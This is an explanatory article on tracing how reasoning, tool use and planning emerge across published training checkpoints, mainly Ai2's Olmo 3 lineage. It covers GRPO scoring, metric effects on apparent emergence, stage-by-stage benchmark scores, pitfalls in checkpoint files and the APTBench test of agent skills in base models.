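# Tracing reasoning, tool use and planning through released post-training checkpoints

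## Training stages, checkpoints and what it means for an ability to emerge

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model in stages, with different data and goals, and save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Makers of open-weight models usually publish only the final checkpoint. A few also publish earlier ones, so anyone can run versions of the model from several points in its training and look for when it became able to reason through a problem, use a tool or follow a plan.

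These abilities matter most in agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It writes text, sends commands to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the results, and repeats until it finishes or reaches its step limit. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls reinforcement learning, which comes late in training, the critical mechanism for turning such abilities into robust behaviour. Checkpoints let outsiders test such claims. A stage endpoint is the checkpoint from the end of a training stage, a step checkpoint comes from partway through one, and a lineage is a chain of checkpoints in which each was made from the one before.

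### The usual order of training

Recent models go through something like this sequence, though developers rearrange it and sometimes skip a stage.

| Stage | Training material | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of general text | Probability of the next token |
| Mid-training | A smaller, selected mix: mathematics, code, instructions, sometimes agent records | Probability of the next token |
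| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with example responses | Probability of the example response |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of responses to one prompt, one marked as better | How strongly the model favours the better response, relative to a frozen reference copy |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Problems with checkable answers, and the model's own attempts at them | Average reward from an automatic checker |
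| Agentic reinforcement learning (agentic RL) | Tasks with tools or an environment, and the model's own attempts at them | Average total reward over a whole attempt |

Pretraining uses by far the most data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for its model family, compared with 100 billion of mid-training. The base model is the model before SFT begins, and SFT and all later training are post-training.

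The break between base and post-trained models is less clean than those names suggest, because a base model may already have been trained on examples of reasoning and acting. The Olmo 3 developers included instructions and thinking traces, which are written-out chains of reasoning, in mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. Wolfe notes in *Agentic RL* that recent work also adds agent records to pretraining and mid-training. A skill in a base model may therefore come from ordinary text or from examples that developers added on purpose.

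SFT trains the model to imitate example responses, whether or not it would have found them itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a checker scores them. In RLVR, each attempt is a single response to a prompt and gets one score. In agentic RL, the model acts, the environment changes, and the model observes part of the new state before acting again. Zhang and colleagues divide its actions into text, which changes nothing outside the conversation, and commands, which fetch information or change the environment. The reward often arrives only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which of many tool calls contributed to it.

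### How group-relative scoring works

Much of this reinforcement learning uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO does without it. The model attempts the same question several times, and the average score of the group serves as the yardstick:

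$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. In the basic version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

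Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is about +2.65. If none are right, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

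Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, the group's standard deviation sets the strength of the update. If $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous. From recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time yields eight failures in about two groups out of three. GRPO can't learn from a problem that the model never solves, so any progress on it has to come from training on other problems.

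Developers often modify the formula. Ettinger and colleagues drop the division by the standard deviation, because dividing gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. They also discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Wolfe reports that the developers of GLM-5.2 went back to PPO for long agent tasks, where attempts at the same task split into different numbers of pieces, which makes comparing them as a group awkward.

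### What an agent's record contains

A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. It contains the instructions, the model's text, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. The following short, invented example shows these parts.

Someone gives an agent a file of shop sales and asks which month brought in the most money. The model writes a plan to open the file, add up the revenue for each month and report the largest total. It writes a small program that sums a column named "revenue", and places it between markers that the surrounding software recognises as a tool call. The software pauses the model, runs the program and inserts the result into the text, in this case an error message showing that the file has no such column, only "units" and "unit price". The model writes that revenue must be units times price, sends a corrected program, receives twelve totals and answers "March".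 A checker compares this with the stored answer and gives it a score of 1.

For measurement, reasoning is the intermediate text that the answer depends on. The usual test scores final answers to problems that take several inferences. A stricter test is to delete or alter the intermediate text and check whether the answer changes. If the second program goes wrong without the line about multiplying units by price, the answer depended at least partly on that line.

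Tool use involves several skills that can improve separately: calling a tool when necessary, choosing the right one, writing a call that runs, and using the result. The first program in the example was a well-formed call that relied on a wrong guess about the file, so it would count as correct if scored on format but not if scored on successful execution.

Zhang and colleagues define planning as deliberation over a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. A researcher can compare a model's written plan with its later actions, or change the plan and see whether the actions change too. Written plans are imperfect evidence, because a model can write a plan without following it, or act in a sensible order without writing a plan. That is one reason to look at the model's internal activity as well as its text.

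### Four things people mean by "emerge"

People sometimes say that an ability has emerged when it is elicitable, meaning that the model succeeds if the prompt includes worked examples, or if someone samples a hundred attempts and finds a good one. Researchers often report success over repeated samples as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a pass@100 of over 99%, but a user who asks once will see it fail 95% of the time.

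An ability is present by default when the model shows it on its first attempt at a plain request, without coaching. SFT can quickly make an ability present by default if the model lacked only a convention, such as how and when to write a tool call.

Researchers who study a model's internals use "emerge" for something that users wouldn't see. They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from them, such as whether the last command failed. If the probe works on new examples, the model represents that information, but it may not use it. For example, a probe could detect the failed command in a model that then continues as if the command had worked.

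An ability can also be reliable over a whole task, where the model gets the plan, the tool calls, the reading of results and the corrections all right in one trajectory. This is the most demanding sense and the closest to what people want from an agent.

The same ability can emerge at a different date under each sense. Suppose we trace error correction in the sales example through a lineage with many step checkpoints. Halfway through mid-training, a probe can detect from the activations that the program failed. By the end of mid-training, the model repairs the program if the prompt includes two example repairs. After SFT, it does so without examples. It finishes most tasks of this kind only after several hundred steps of agentic RL. Four research teams could therefore report four different dates for error correction and all be right. The order could also differ. For example, SFT might teach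 a model to write tidy plans by default before any probe finds a trace of later steps in its activations.

When an ability appears to emerge also depends on the success threshold and the spacing of checkpoints. A team that calls an ability present at 10% success will date it earlier than a team that requires 50%. If the developer saved only stage endpoints, researchers can only place the change between two of them.

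### When steady progress looks sudden

Small errors compound, which affects reliability over a whole task. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of finishing is that probability raised to the twentieth power.

| Success per step | Success on the 20-step task | Task length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 0.01 | 3 steps |
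| 0.90 | about 0.12 | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | about 0.36 | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | about 0.82 | 69 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 percentage points to task success. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99, a slightly smaller gain, adds about 70. A chart of task success would therefore show a long flat stretch and then a surge, while a chart of success per step would show a steady climb. At 0.80 per step, a model would fail all 100 such tasks in a test about three times in ten, which could look like complete inability.

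*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same point about task length. Once step accuracy passes a high threshold, small further gains let a model complete much longer tasks. The paper also found that real models do not keep a constant accuracy over a long task and may correct their mistakes, so the table is only a guide to the shape of the curve. For example, if an agent at 0.90 per step learns to catch and repair half of its errors, its effective rate rises to 0.95 and its task success triples, even though its first attempts are no more accurate.

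Researchers have already debated this effect, though for bigger models rather than later checkpoints. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples, including GPT-3, which stayed near zero on a test of short arithmetic until it reached 13 billion parameters. They granted that all-or-nothing scoring might hide steady gains, but thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, which also appeared on classification tasks. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps came mainly from the choice of metric. Over 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under exact matching or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks or none. When they scored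 GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, its progress looked smooth. When they replaced the multiple-choice grade with a score based on probabilities, the jumps of another model family, LaMDA, disappeared. Their explanation has the same form as the 20-step example, with tokens in place of steps, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the independence it assumes is not true. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offered a counterexample, a retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

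The argument from layers has little bearing on checkpoints, since the number of layers normally stays fixed along a lineage, but the question of metrics applies fully. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but climbs steadily on a finer one. Reporting both measures is more useful than deciding whether to call the ability emergent. Someone who needs the whole task done may get nothing from 19 correct steps out of 20. The jump in finished tasks therefore matters to that person, although it is weak evidence that anything abrupt happened inside the model.

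### Why the final model is not enough

Suppose a finished model reads an error message and repairs its program. It may have learned to do this from programmers' forums in pretraining, agent records in mid-training, imitation in SFT or rewards in reinforcement learning. Any of these can produce the same behaviour, and further tests on the final weights will only describe that behaviour in more detail. To tell them apart, a researcher needs at least the base model, which developers do not always release. Ettinger and colleagues point to Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model without a public base version.

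Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage can show that an ability changed during that stage, but explaining the change also requires the training data, including the data from earlier stages. Ettinger and colleagues observe that the leading open work on RLVR starts from models whose earlier training data outsiders cannot inspect. If mid-training included a benchmark's questions, a higher score after RLVR may reflect answers that were already in the training data. They warn that spurious rewards can work as well as true ones in that case.

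## The Olmo 3 release and what public checkpoints make possible

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the Olmo 3 family of language models in November 2025 and added longer-trained versions, Olmo 3.1, in December. Olmo 3 is probably the most complete public lineage, because Ai2 published the data and code for every stage along with the checkpoints.

The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights (7B and 32B). Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the first 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days.

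### One base model and three branches

All models of the same size share a base model. Ai2 pretrained and mid-trained it, then trained it on long documents so that it could handle 65,536 tokens at once, eight times as many as before. The lineage then splits into Think, Instruct and RL-Zero models. Think models write out long reasoning before they answer. Instruct models answer directly and can call functions, which are tools that a model invokes by name with arguments. RL-Zero models, which exist only at 7B, are trained with RLVR directly from the base model.

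| 7B checkpoint | Made from | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | Base | 2.27 million examples with thinking traces |
| Think DPO | Think SFT | 200,000 response pairs |
| Think | Think DPO | About 105,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat |
| Instruct SFT | Think SFT | 2.15 million examples without thinking traces, including 228,000 of tool use |
| Instruct DPO | Instruct SFT | 260,000 response pairs |
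| Instruct | Instruct DPO | 172,000 prompts in the same four areas |
| RL-Zero | Base | One area per model, or a mix; the mathematics set has 13,300 prompts |

The Instruct branch starts from Think SFT rather than the base model. Ettinger and colleagues tried both starting points with an intermediate 7B version. Starting from Think SFT raised its average over ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8, and its answers stayed short, with no leftover thinking traces.

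Instruct SFT's starting checkpoint is easy to miss because a table in Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* places Instruct SFT directly below the base model. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how language models cooperate, uses the Olmo 3 base model, Instruct SFT and Instruct DPO as one of its seven lineages. In that lineage, the step from base to SFT includes two rounds of SFT and more than four million examples.

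Step checkpoints exist for both base training and post-training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints of the base model, from step 0, before any training, to the end of the long-context stage. For post-training, Ai2 stores step checkpoints as named revisions of each model on Hugging Face. The model card gives step_1375 of the 32B Instruct SFT run as an example and includes code for listing the others. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used seven reinforcement learning checkpoints from between steps 50 and 275. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed the RL-Zero model for code across 2,400 steps.

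Some stages end in a checkpoint made by averaging others. The final Think SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints that Ai2 trained with different learning rates. For the 32B base model, Ai2 averaged two mid-training runs, and then the last three checkpoints of the long-context stage. A researcher who plots results from step checkpoints up to an averaged one may see a jump at the end caused by the averaging rather than by a training step.

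### What went into each stage

Ettinger and colleagues included thinking traces from other models in mid-training, and some of these traces showed backtracking, checking and managing goals. On Ai2's group of mathematics tests for base models, the 7B model scored 23.5 after pretraining, 59.8 after mid-training and 54.4 after the long-context stage. Its code scores at the same stages were 19.8, 31.9 and 30.6. Much of its mathematical ability was therefore in place before post-training started.

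For Think SFT, Ai2 used thinking traces from two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For Think DPO, it paired responses from the 32B Qwen3 model with responses from the 0.6B version, so that one response in each pair was usually much better than the other. In the RLVR stage, programs check the mathematics, code and instruction-following answers, but another language model grades the chat answers, so the term "verifiable" is only partly accurate.

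Function-calling data first appears in Instruct SFT, where it makes up about a tenth of the examples. Ai2 collected about 29,000 trajectories in which agents built on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 used real tools to search scientific papers and the web. These cover only 11 functions. Another 200,000 trajectories cover 42,600 functions, but language models generated everything in them, including the user's request and the tool's reply. Only 24% of these simulated trajectories involve several tool interactions for one request, compared with 42% of the paper searches and 76% of the web searches.

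The DPO and reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct include no tool-use set. Olmo 3 therefore has no agentic RL stage, and studying one requires another release.

### Scores by stage

The following table shows reported scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The 32B Think model has a fourth score because Ai2 extended its RLVR run from 750 steps to 2,300 for Olmo 3.1.

| Test | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct |
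|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 57.6, 62.7, 64.6 | 66.2, 70.7, 72.5, 78.1 | 7.2, 20.4, 32.5 | 8.2, 23.3, 57.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9, 60.6, 66.5 | 70.5, 74.5, 76.0, 80.1 | 18.0, 28.4, 32.9 | 30.6, 51.1, 61.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8, 75.1, 75.2 | 75.8, 81.9, 83.5, 83.3 | 20.0, 18.8, 29.5 | 35.4, 49.6, 54.7 |
| BFCL (choosing functions and arguments) | Not reported | Not reported | 48.9, 49.6, 49.8 | 57.0, 58.6, 58.8 |
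| SimpleQA (facts, with web search) | Not reported | Not reported | 74.2, 79.8, 79.3 | 82.3, 85.3, 84.7 |
| LitQA2 (scientific papers, with search) | Not reported | Not reported | 38.0, 43.3, 38.2 | 47.6, 53.3, 55.6 |

The Think models already reason well after SFT, and the later stages improve on that. The longer RLVR run raised the 32B model's AIME score by more than five points but left its programming score flat. The largest gain was on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where the model's score rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Ettinger and colleagues stopped at 2,300 steps because they ran out of computing power, and they note that performance was still improving.

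After SFT, the BFCL function-calling score rose by less than two points at either model size, which fits the absence of tool-use data from the later stages. The table can't show how much Instruct SFT itself contributed, because there are no function-calling scores for the base model or Think SFT.

The 7B model's rise and fall on LitQA2 deserves little weight. Ai2 tested it on 75 questions, so a five-point change is about four questions, and a score near 40% has a standard error of almost six points. SimpleQA scores depend almost entirely on the tools. The final 7B model scores 3.3 without them and 79.2 with them.

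### Why a jump between endpoints has no single cause

A new training stage usually changes the data, the objective and the form of the output together. The clearest example in the table is the AIME score at 7B, which is 57.6 for Think SFT but 7.2 for Instruct SFT, which Ai2 made from it. The second round of SFT taught the model to answer without long reasoning, which leaves far fewer tokens for working out a contest problem. It is unlikely to have erased most of the model's mathematical ability, but some forgetting may have happened too, and we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed. RLVR later helped bring the score back up to 32.5. Someone who looked only at the Instruct models could easily conclude that RLVR had taught them mathematics from almost nothing, when the Think SFT model they came from was already good at it.

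Ravulapalli and Chadha similarly warn that their comparison of OLMo 2 stages does not isolate the effect of any one training objective. Isolating an effect requires repeating the training with one thing changed, which Ettinger and colleagues did several times.

One experiment compared two ways of training a 7B Think SFT model on the good responses from the DPO data. When the researchers trained the model to imitate those responses, its average over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used DPO to make it prefer the same responses over weak ones, the average rose to 72.9. The gain from DPO therefore depended on contrasting the good responses with weak ones.

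Another experiment ran RLVR for 1,000 steps from the SFT model and from the DPO model. These are the averages over the same ten tests:

| | Without RLVR | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| With DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO adds 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 with it, so the two stages seem to contribute mostly separate gains. A sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR endpoints would lack the top-right cell, RLVR without DPO, so readers could not tell whether RLVR needed DPO first. But each cell comes from one evaluation run, so the difference between 2.6 and 2.2 means little.

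Output format alone can reduce a model's benchmark score to zero. In a small mid-training experiment, Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data with the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The model then wrote those markers into its answers, the scoring program could not read the answers properly, and the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, dropped from 49.4 to 0. With the same chat layout in ordinary text, the score was 46.0. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) also attributes low scores for some early checkpoints of SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, to answer format rather than a lack of ability.

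Even comparing model sizes is risky. RLVR raised the AIME score of the 32B Instruct model by 34.6 points and that of the 7B model by 12.1, but Ai2 allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens when it trained the larger model and only 8,000 for the smaller one. AIME scores tend to rise with response length, so these results alone don't show that larger models gain more from reinforcement learning.

Ai2 tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and chose among the resulting checkpoints partly by their test scores, so some of a stage's apparent gain may come from picking the best of several attempts.

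### What branches allow

In a single chain of checkpoints, each checkpoint reflects all the training before it. A habit that appears after RLVR may depend on the earlier SFT, but the chain has no checkpoint trained with RLVR and without that SFT. Branches provide some of these missing versions.

RL-Zero is the most useful of them because it shows what RLVR does to a base model that has had no SFT or DPO, which makes it a natural test of whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning. The RL-Zero models can also be compared with each other because they share a base model and a training method but are trained on different problems. If a change appears in the code model but not in the mathematics model, the likely cause is the code problems or their rewards. If it appears in both, the cause is more likely something they share.

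*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints at 7B: the base model, three Think models, three Instruct models and six RL-Zero models. It also gives the Think models an empty thinking section, so that they answer without writing out their reasoning. If their answers are still less varied, the cause must lie in the weights and not just in the reasoning text.

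Comparing branches still doesn't isolate the cause of a difference, because Think and Instruct differ in data, response length and order of training, and Ai2 published only one finished run of most models. A difference between them is a good reason to run a controlled experiment, and the public files sometimes make one practical.

### Matching the question to the evidence

A pair of endpoints can answer only the first question in this table. The others need more.

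| Question | What a researcher needs | What Olmo 3 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Did an ability change during a stage? | Endpoints from before and after | Yes, on all three branches |
| When did it change, and did it change back? | Step checkpoints | Yes, as revisions of each model |
| Had the model already seen the skill or the test questions? | Data from this stage and every earlier one | Yes |
| Does an agent do better on the tasks it trained on than on new ones? | Environments: tasks, tools and checkers | Tasks and checkers for single responses, but no agentic RL environments |
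| Which attempts did training reward? | Logs that contain the attempts and their scores | Training logs, which may not contain every attempt |
| Would the same recipe give the same result again? | Repeated runs with different random seeds | Two mid-training runs at 32B |
| Which ingredient caused the change? | A new run that changes only that ingredient | Data and code for running one |

Step checkpoints matter most when a behaviour rises and then falls during training, because the final checkpoint alone doesn't show the peak. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* reports that one kind of unwanted behaviour was most common at step 200 of RLVR and by the end was less common than it had been after SFT.

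Repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance. The two 32B mid-training runs used the same recipe with different random seeds and scored 66.8 and 65.4 on the mathematics tests, up from 48.4 before mid-training. The 1.4-point gap between them is small next to a gain of 17 or 18 points, so the gain is real. Many post-training gains in the earlier table are only a few points, and there is no second run to compare them with.

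A researcher can find a cause by restarting training from a saved checkpoint. This works best if the developer also saved the optimizer state, the running record that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Without it, the restarted run begins with a disturbance that the original did not have. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used a public OLMo 2 checkpoint with its optimizer state to rerun every stage from mid-training through RLVR on a model with one billion weights. It used the same post-training settings for a treated model and a control, and saved checkpoints as often as every 200 steps in RLVR.

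*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead varied the starting point, running the same reinforcement learning on 25 pretraining checkpoints and 12 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. This design can show how a model's earlier training affects what it gains from reinforcement learning, which no comparison of finished models can do.

### Other public checkpoints

OLMo 2, the previous generation, has public checkpoints from pretraining through RLVR. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* lists six released step checkpoints for the 7B Instruct model, one every 60 steps up to step 360, plus the final checkpoint. OLMo 2 Instruct does not support function calling, so it suits studies of reasoning better than studies of agents.

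Tülu 3, also from Ai2, applies SFT and DPO to Meta's Llama 3.1. Its post-training data is public, but Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so outsiders can't check what the base model had already been trained on.

SmolLM3 has three billion weights and public checkpoints from pretraining, SFT and preference training, as well as the final model. These are useful for checking whether findings from Olmo 3 hold in another model. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* found that Olmo 3's typical confidence in its answers stayed near 0.6 through most of pretraining, was 0.75 in the base model and jumped to 0.97 after SFT. In SmolLM3, confidence rose from 0.64 in the base model to 0.91 in the final one. Because models from two developers with different data showed the same pattern, it is less likely to be an accident of Ai2's recipe.

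One weakness of comparisons across many lineages is that stages with the same name can involve different training. *Coopshift* has an "aligned" checkpoint for each of its seven lineages, but four of these come from DPO and the other three from different kinds of reinforcement learning.

OpenEuroLLM, a European project that develops open models, repeated Ai2's Think SFT stage at 7B and saved more intermediate checkpoints. Its *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* contains 20 checkpoints from step 500 to step 42,856, spaced more closely at the start, where the model changes fastest. The project used language models as judges to compare its final model with Ai2's on two sets of chat prompts, and found that it matched. This is good evidence that the models are similar at chat, but weaker evidence that they are similar at mathematics or planning. They can't be identical, because Ai2's final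 SFT model is an average of two checkpoints.

Fewer public checkpoints are available for agents. OpenThinker-Agent, Agent-STAR and SkillRL have published some. A larger collection comes from AgentPTB, a set of post-training runs on the base model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each run has a coding agent as its "driver", such as Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. AgentPTB's *kimi.h015.rl_sharedterm.step_20* (2026) explains that the number after "h" is the hour of the 100-hour run at which the checkpoint was saved. Sorting by hour gives the chronological order, but a checkpoint from hour 74 may not descend from one at hour 15, because a driver can abandon one attempt and start another.

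### Checking the files first

Some mistakes in public checkpoints look like findings. AgentPTB's files had a fault in the setting that tells a model when to stop. One checkpoint, *opus-high-v1.step60*, lacks the token that ends each of the assistant's turns, so it continues past the end of its answer until it runs out of room. AgentPTB warns that the checkpoint's scores are therefore "a floor, not a measurement". On 28 August 2026, AgentPTB repaired other checkpoints by changing one configuration file, without changing the weights. A researcher who compared a faulty checkpoint with a later, repaired one could conclude that the later model had learned to finish its tasks when only the stop setting had changed.

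Duplicate checkpoint files can make an ability appear unchanged on a plot even if the model was changing. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded Pythia-2.8B, from a family of models with public pretraining checkpoints, because some checkpoints labeled as different had identical weights. For the RL-Zero code model, they used only five step checkpoints, which they describe as "collision-free".

Checkpoint labels also need checking. One AgentPTB page describes a checkpoint from hour 15 of a run in its heading and details, but its family tree entry names one from hour 74. Ai2's card for the 32B Instruct SFT model lists the Think datasets for the 7B model, along with Think DPO and RLVR data, although the Instruct branch splits from the Think branch before those stages. Several cards probably share the same text. The Olmo 3 paper is a more reliable source for which checkpoint was trained from which. Another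 model family, InternLM2, has two public base models. *Coopshift* used the one that the SFT model's documentation names as the parent, because the other had received extra pretraining.

A few checks catch most of these problems. A researcher can compare the weights of all the checkpoints to find duplicates, read some complete answers to see where they stop, and reproduce at least one published score before measuring anything new. It also helps to compare copies of a checkpoint from different sources. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports that four blocks of weights in Ai2's original file were identical to those in the Hugging Face version.

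Published scores have small inconsistencies too. Ettinger and colleagues report the 32B Think DPO model's score on an instruction-following test as 80.6 in one table and 82.3 in another. Differences of that size between stages need to be measured again before they are worth explaining.

### The case for and against release

Ettinger and colleagues argue that openness should cover the whole process of developing a model, so that others can trace its reasoning back to the training data and make changes at any stage. The best support for this is how little computing outsiders need to use the released checkpoints. Ravulapalli and Chadha did no training and used one machine with eight GPUs, and downloading the checkpoints took longer than the computation. Recreating those checkpoints would have required far more computing than they used.

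Storage is a weak objection to saving more checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, a 32B checkpoint takes about 64 gigabytes. Saving one every 50 steps of the 2,300-step RLVR run would give 46 checkpoints and take about 3 terabytes. Saving every step would take nearly 150 terabytes, and including optimizer states would multiply that, but few questions need so much detail. Storing a sensible selection costs little compared with the millions of dollars spent on training. Judging by the mistakes above, labelling and checking the files may cost more than storing them.

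Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The data and checkpoints together reveal a developer's recipe, including the parts that took the most experiments to get right. Openness also restricts which data a developer can use. Ai2 recreated some datasets because the originals' licences were too restrictive. In a small test, its replacement for one code dataset raised a programming score by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original. Its replacement for a mathematics dataset did slightly better than the original, though with more data, so replacements aren't always worse. A company that won't publish its data could still publish its base model and the final checkpoint from each training stage. Outsiders could then see which stage changed an ability, but they couldn't rule out that the model had been trained on the test questions.

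The remaining worry is misuse, since an early checkpoint may have weaker safeguards than the finished model. Ai2's safety score for the 32B Think model rose from 64.8 after SFT to 83.6 at the end of the extended RLVR run. The Instruct branch's score fell from 92.1 after SFT to 89.5 at the end, so earlier checkpoints are not always less safe. When the final weights are already public, anyone with modest resources can train the safeguards away, so older checkpoints probably add little risk. This reasoning does not apply to a powerful model available only through a paid service, because releasing an intermediate checkpoint would give people most of the model's abilities without the service's monitoring. The developer could instead run outsiders' tests on stored checkpoints, but the outsiders would have to trust that the developer was using the right ones.

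## Agent skills that appear before post-training

Ordinary agent benchmarks are of little use on a base model because they require it to follow long instructions, write tool calls in an exact format and keep going for many turns. A model trained only to continue text fails at these whether it lacks the underlying skill or just the format. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by turning records of successful agents into short questions that a base model can answer by continuing the text.

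They argue that existing tests of base models can't do this job. Six base models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but their post-trained versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark gives an agent 500 real problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the agent must change each project's code until its tests pass.

### Turning a trajectory into a question

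To build an item, Qin and colleagues take a successful trajectory and cut it partway through. Everything before the cut becomes the prompt, and what the agent or person did next becomes the right answer. When several next steps could be reasonable, they make the question multiple choice, usually with wrong options that a language model creates by corrupting the right answer. When the answer is short, such as a single command, the model being tested has to write it. People then check the questions.

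The result is 3,727 questions about software and 2,255 about web research. They cover planning, acting and smaller skills such as finding the faulty lines in a file or checking whether a web page supports a claim.

In one research trajectory, the agent must find out which agrarian university the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025 attended. It first searches for the winner of the election and finds that it was Badra Gunba. It then searches for his education. According to some results, he enrolled at Abkhazian State University, and according to others, he graduated from Saratov State Agrarian University. The agent then stops searching.

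Cutting the trajectory after the first search gives a planning question. The right option is to search for Gunba's education with a correctly written tool call. The five wrong options follow set rules and might be to end the task, open an irrelevant page, repeat the first search, search for the right thing with the wrong keywords, or call a tool that doesn't exist. The prompt starts with three solved questions and ends with an open bracket, so the base model only has to supply a letter. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The full trajectory gives an action question, in which the model reads both sets of results and writes the name of the university.

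For bug-fixing plans, the wrong options are later steps from the same trajectory. In one example, the right next step is to rerun the script that reproduces the bug, and a wrong option is to check whether the change affects other tests. Both steps are sensible, so the question tests whether the model knows which comes first.

### Scores for 14 base models

Qin and colleagues tested 14 base models with between 1.7 billion and one trillion weights. These are eight of them, with scores in percent:

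| Base model | Choose a setup plan | Write the next setup command | Locate the bug | Software average | Research average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5 | 19.9 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 27.9 | 20.5 | 23.7 | 24.3 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 31.6 | 29.0 | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4 | 35.6 | 25.1 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89.2 | 39.8 | 33.6 | 49.9 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.6 | 42.3 | 28.3 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
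| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.2 | 42.1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 66.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 84.0 | 40.7 | 33.6 | 52.6 | 53.1 |

The paper concludes that agent skills need a minimum model size because performance jumps between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. SmolLM3-3B complicates this conclusion, since it is almost twice the size of Qwen3-1.7B but does no better. The paper attributes SmolLM3-3B's weakness to its training data, which its developers did not choose with agents in mind. This is plausible, but models from different developers also differ in many other ways.

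The bug-location scores are surprisingly low. The best models reach 33.6% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. Yet some of these models became good at fixing bugs after post-training. Either most of this skill develops later, or the questions measure it badly, perhaps because the wrong options overlap with the faulty lines. The largest GLM-4.5 model scored exactly zero at writing the next command in a bug fix, while the smaller one scored 27.0. The zero probably reflects output format rather than ability.

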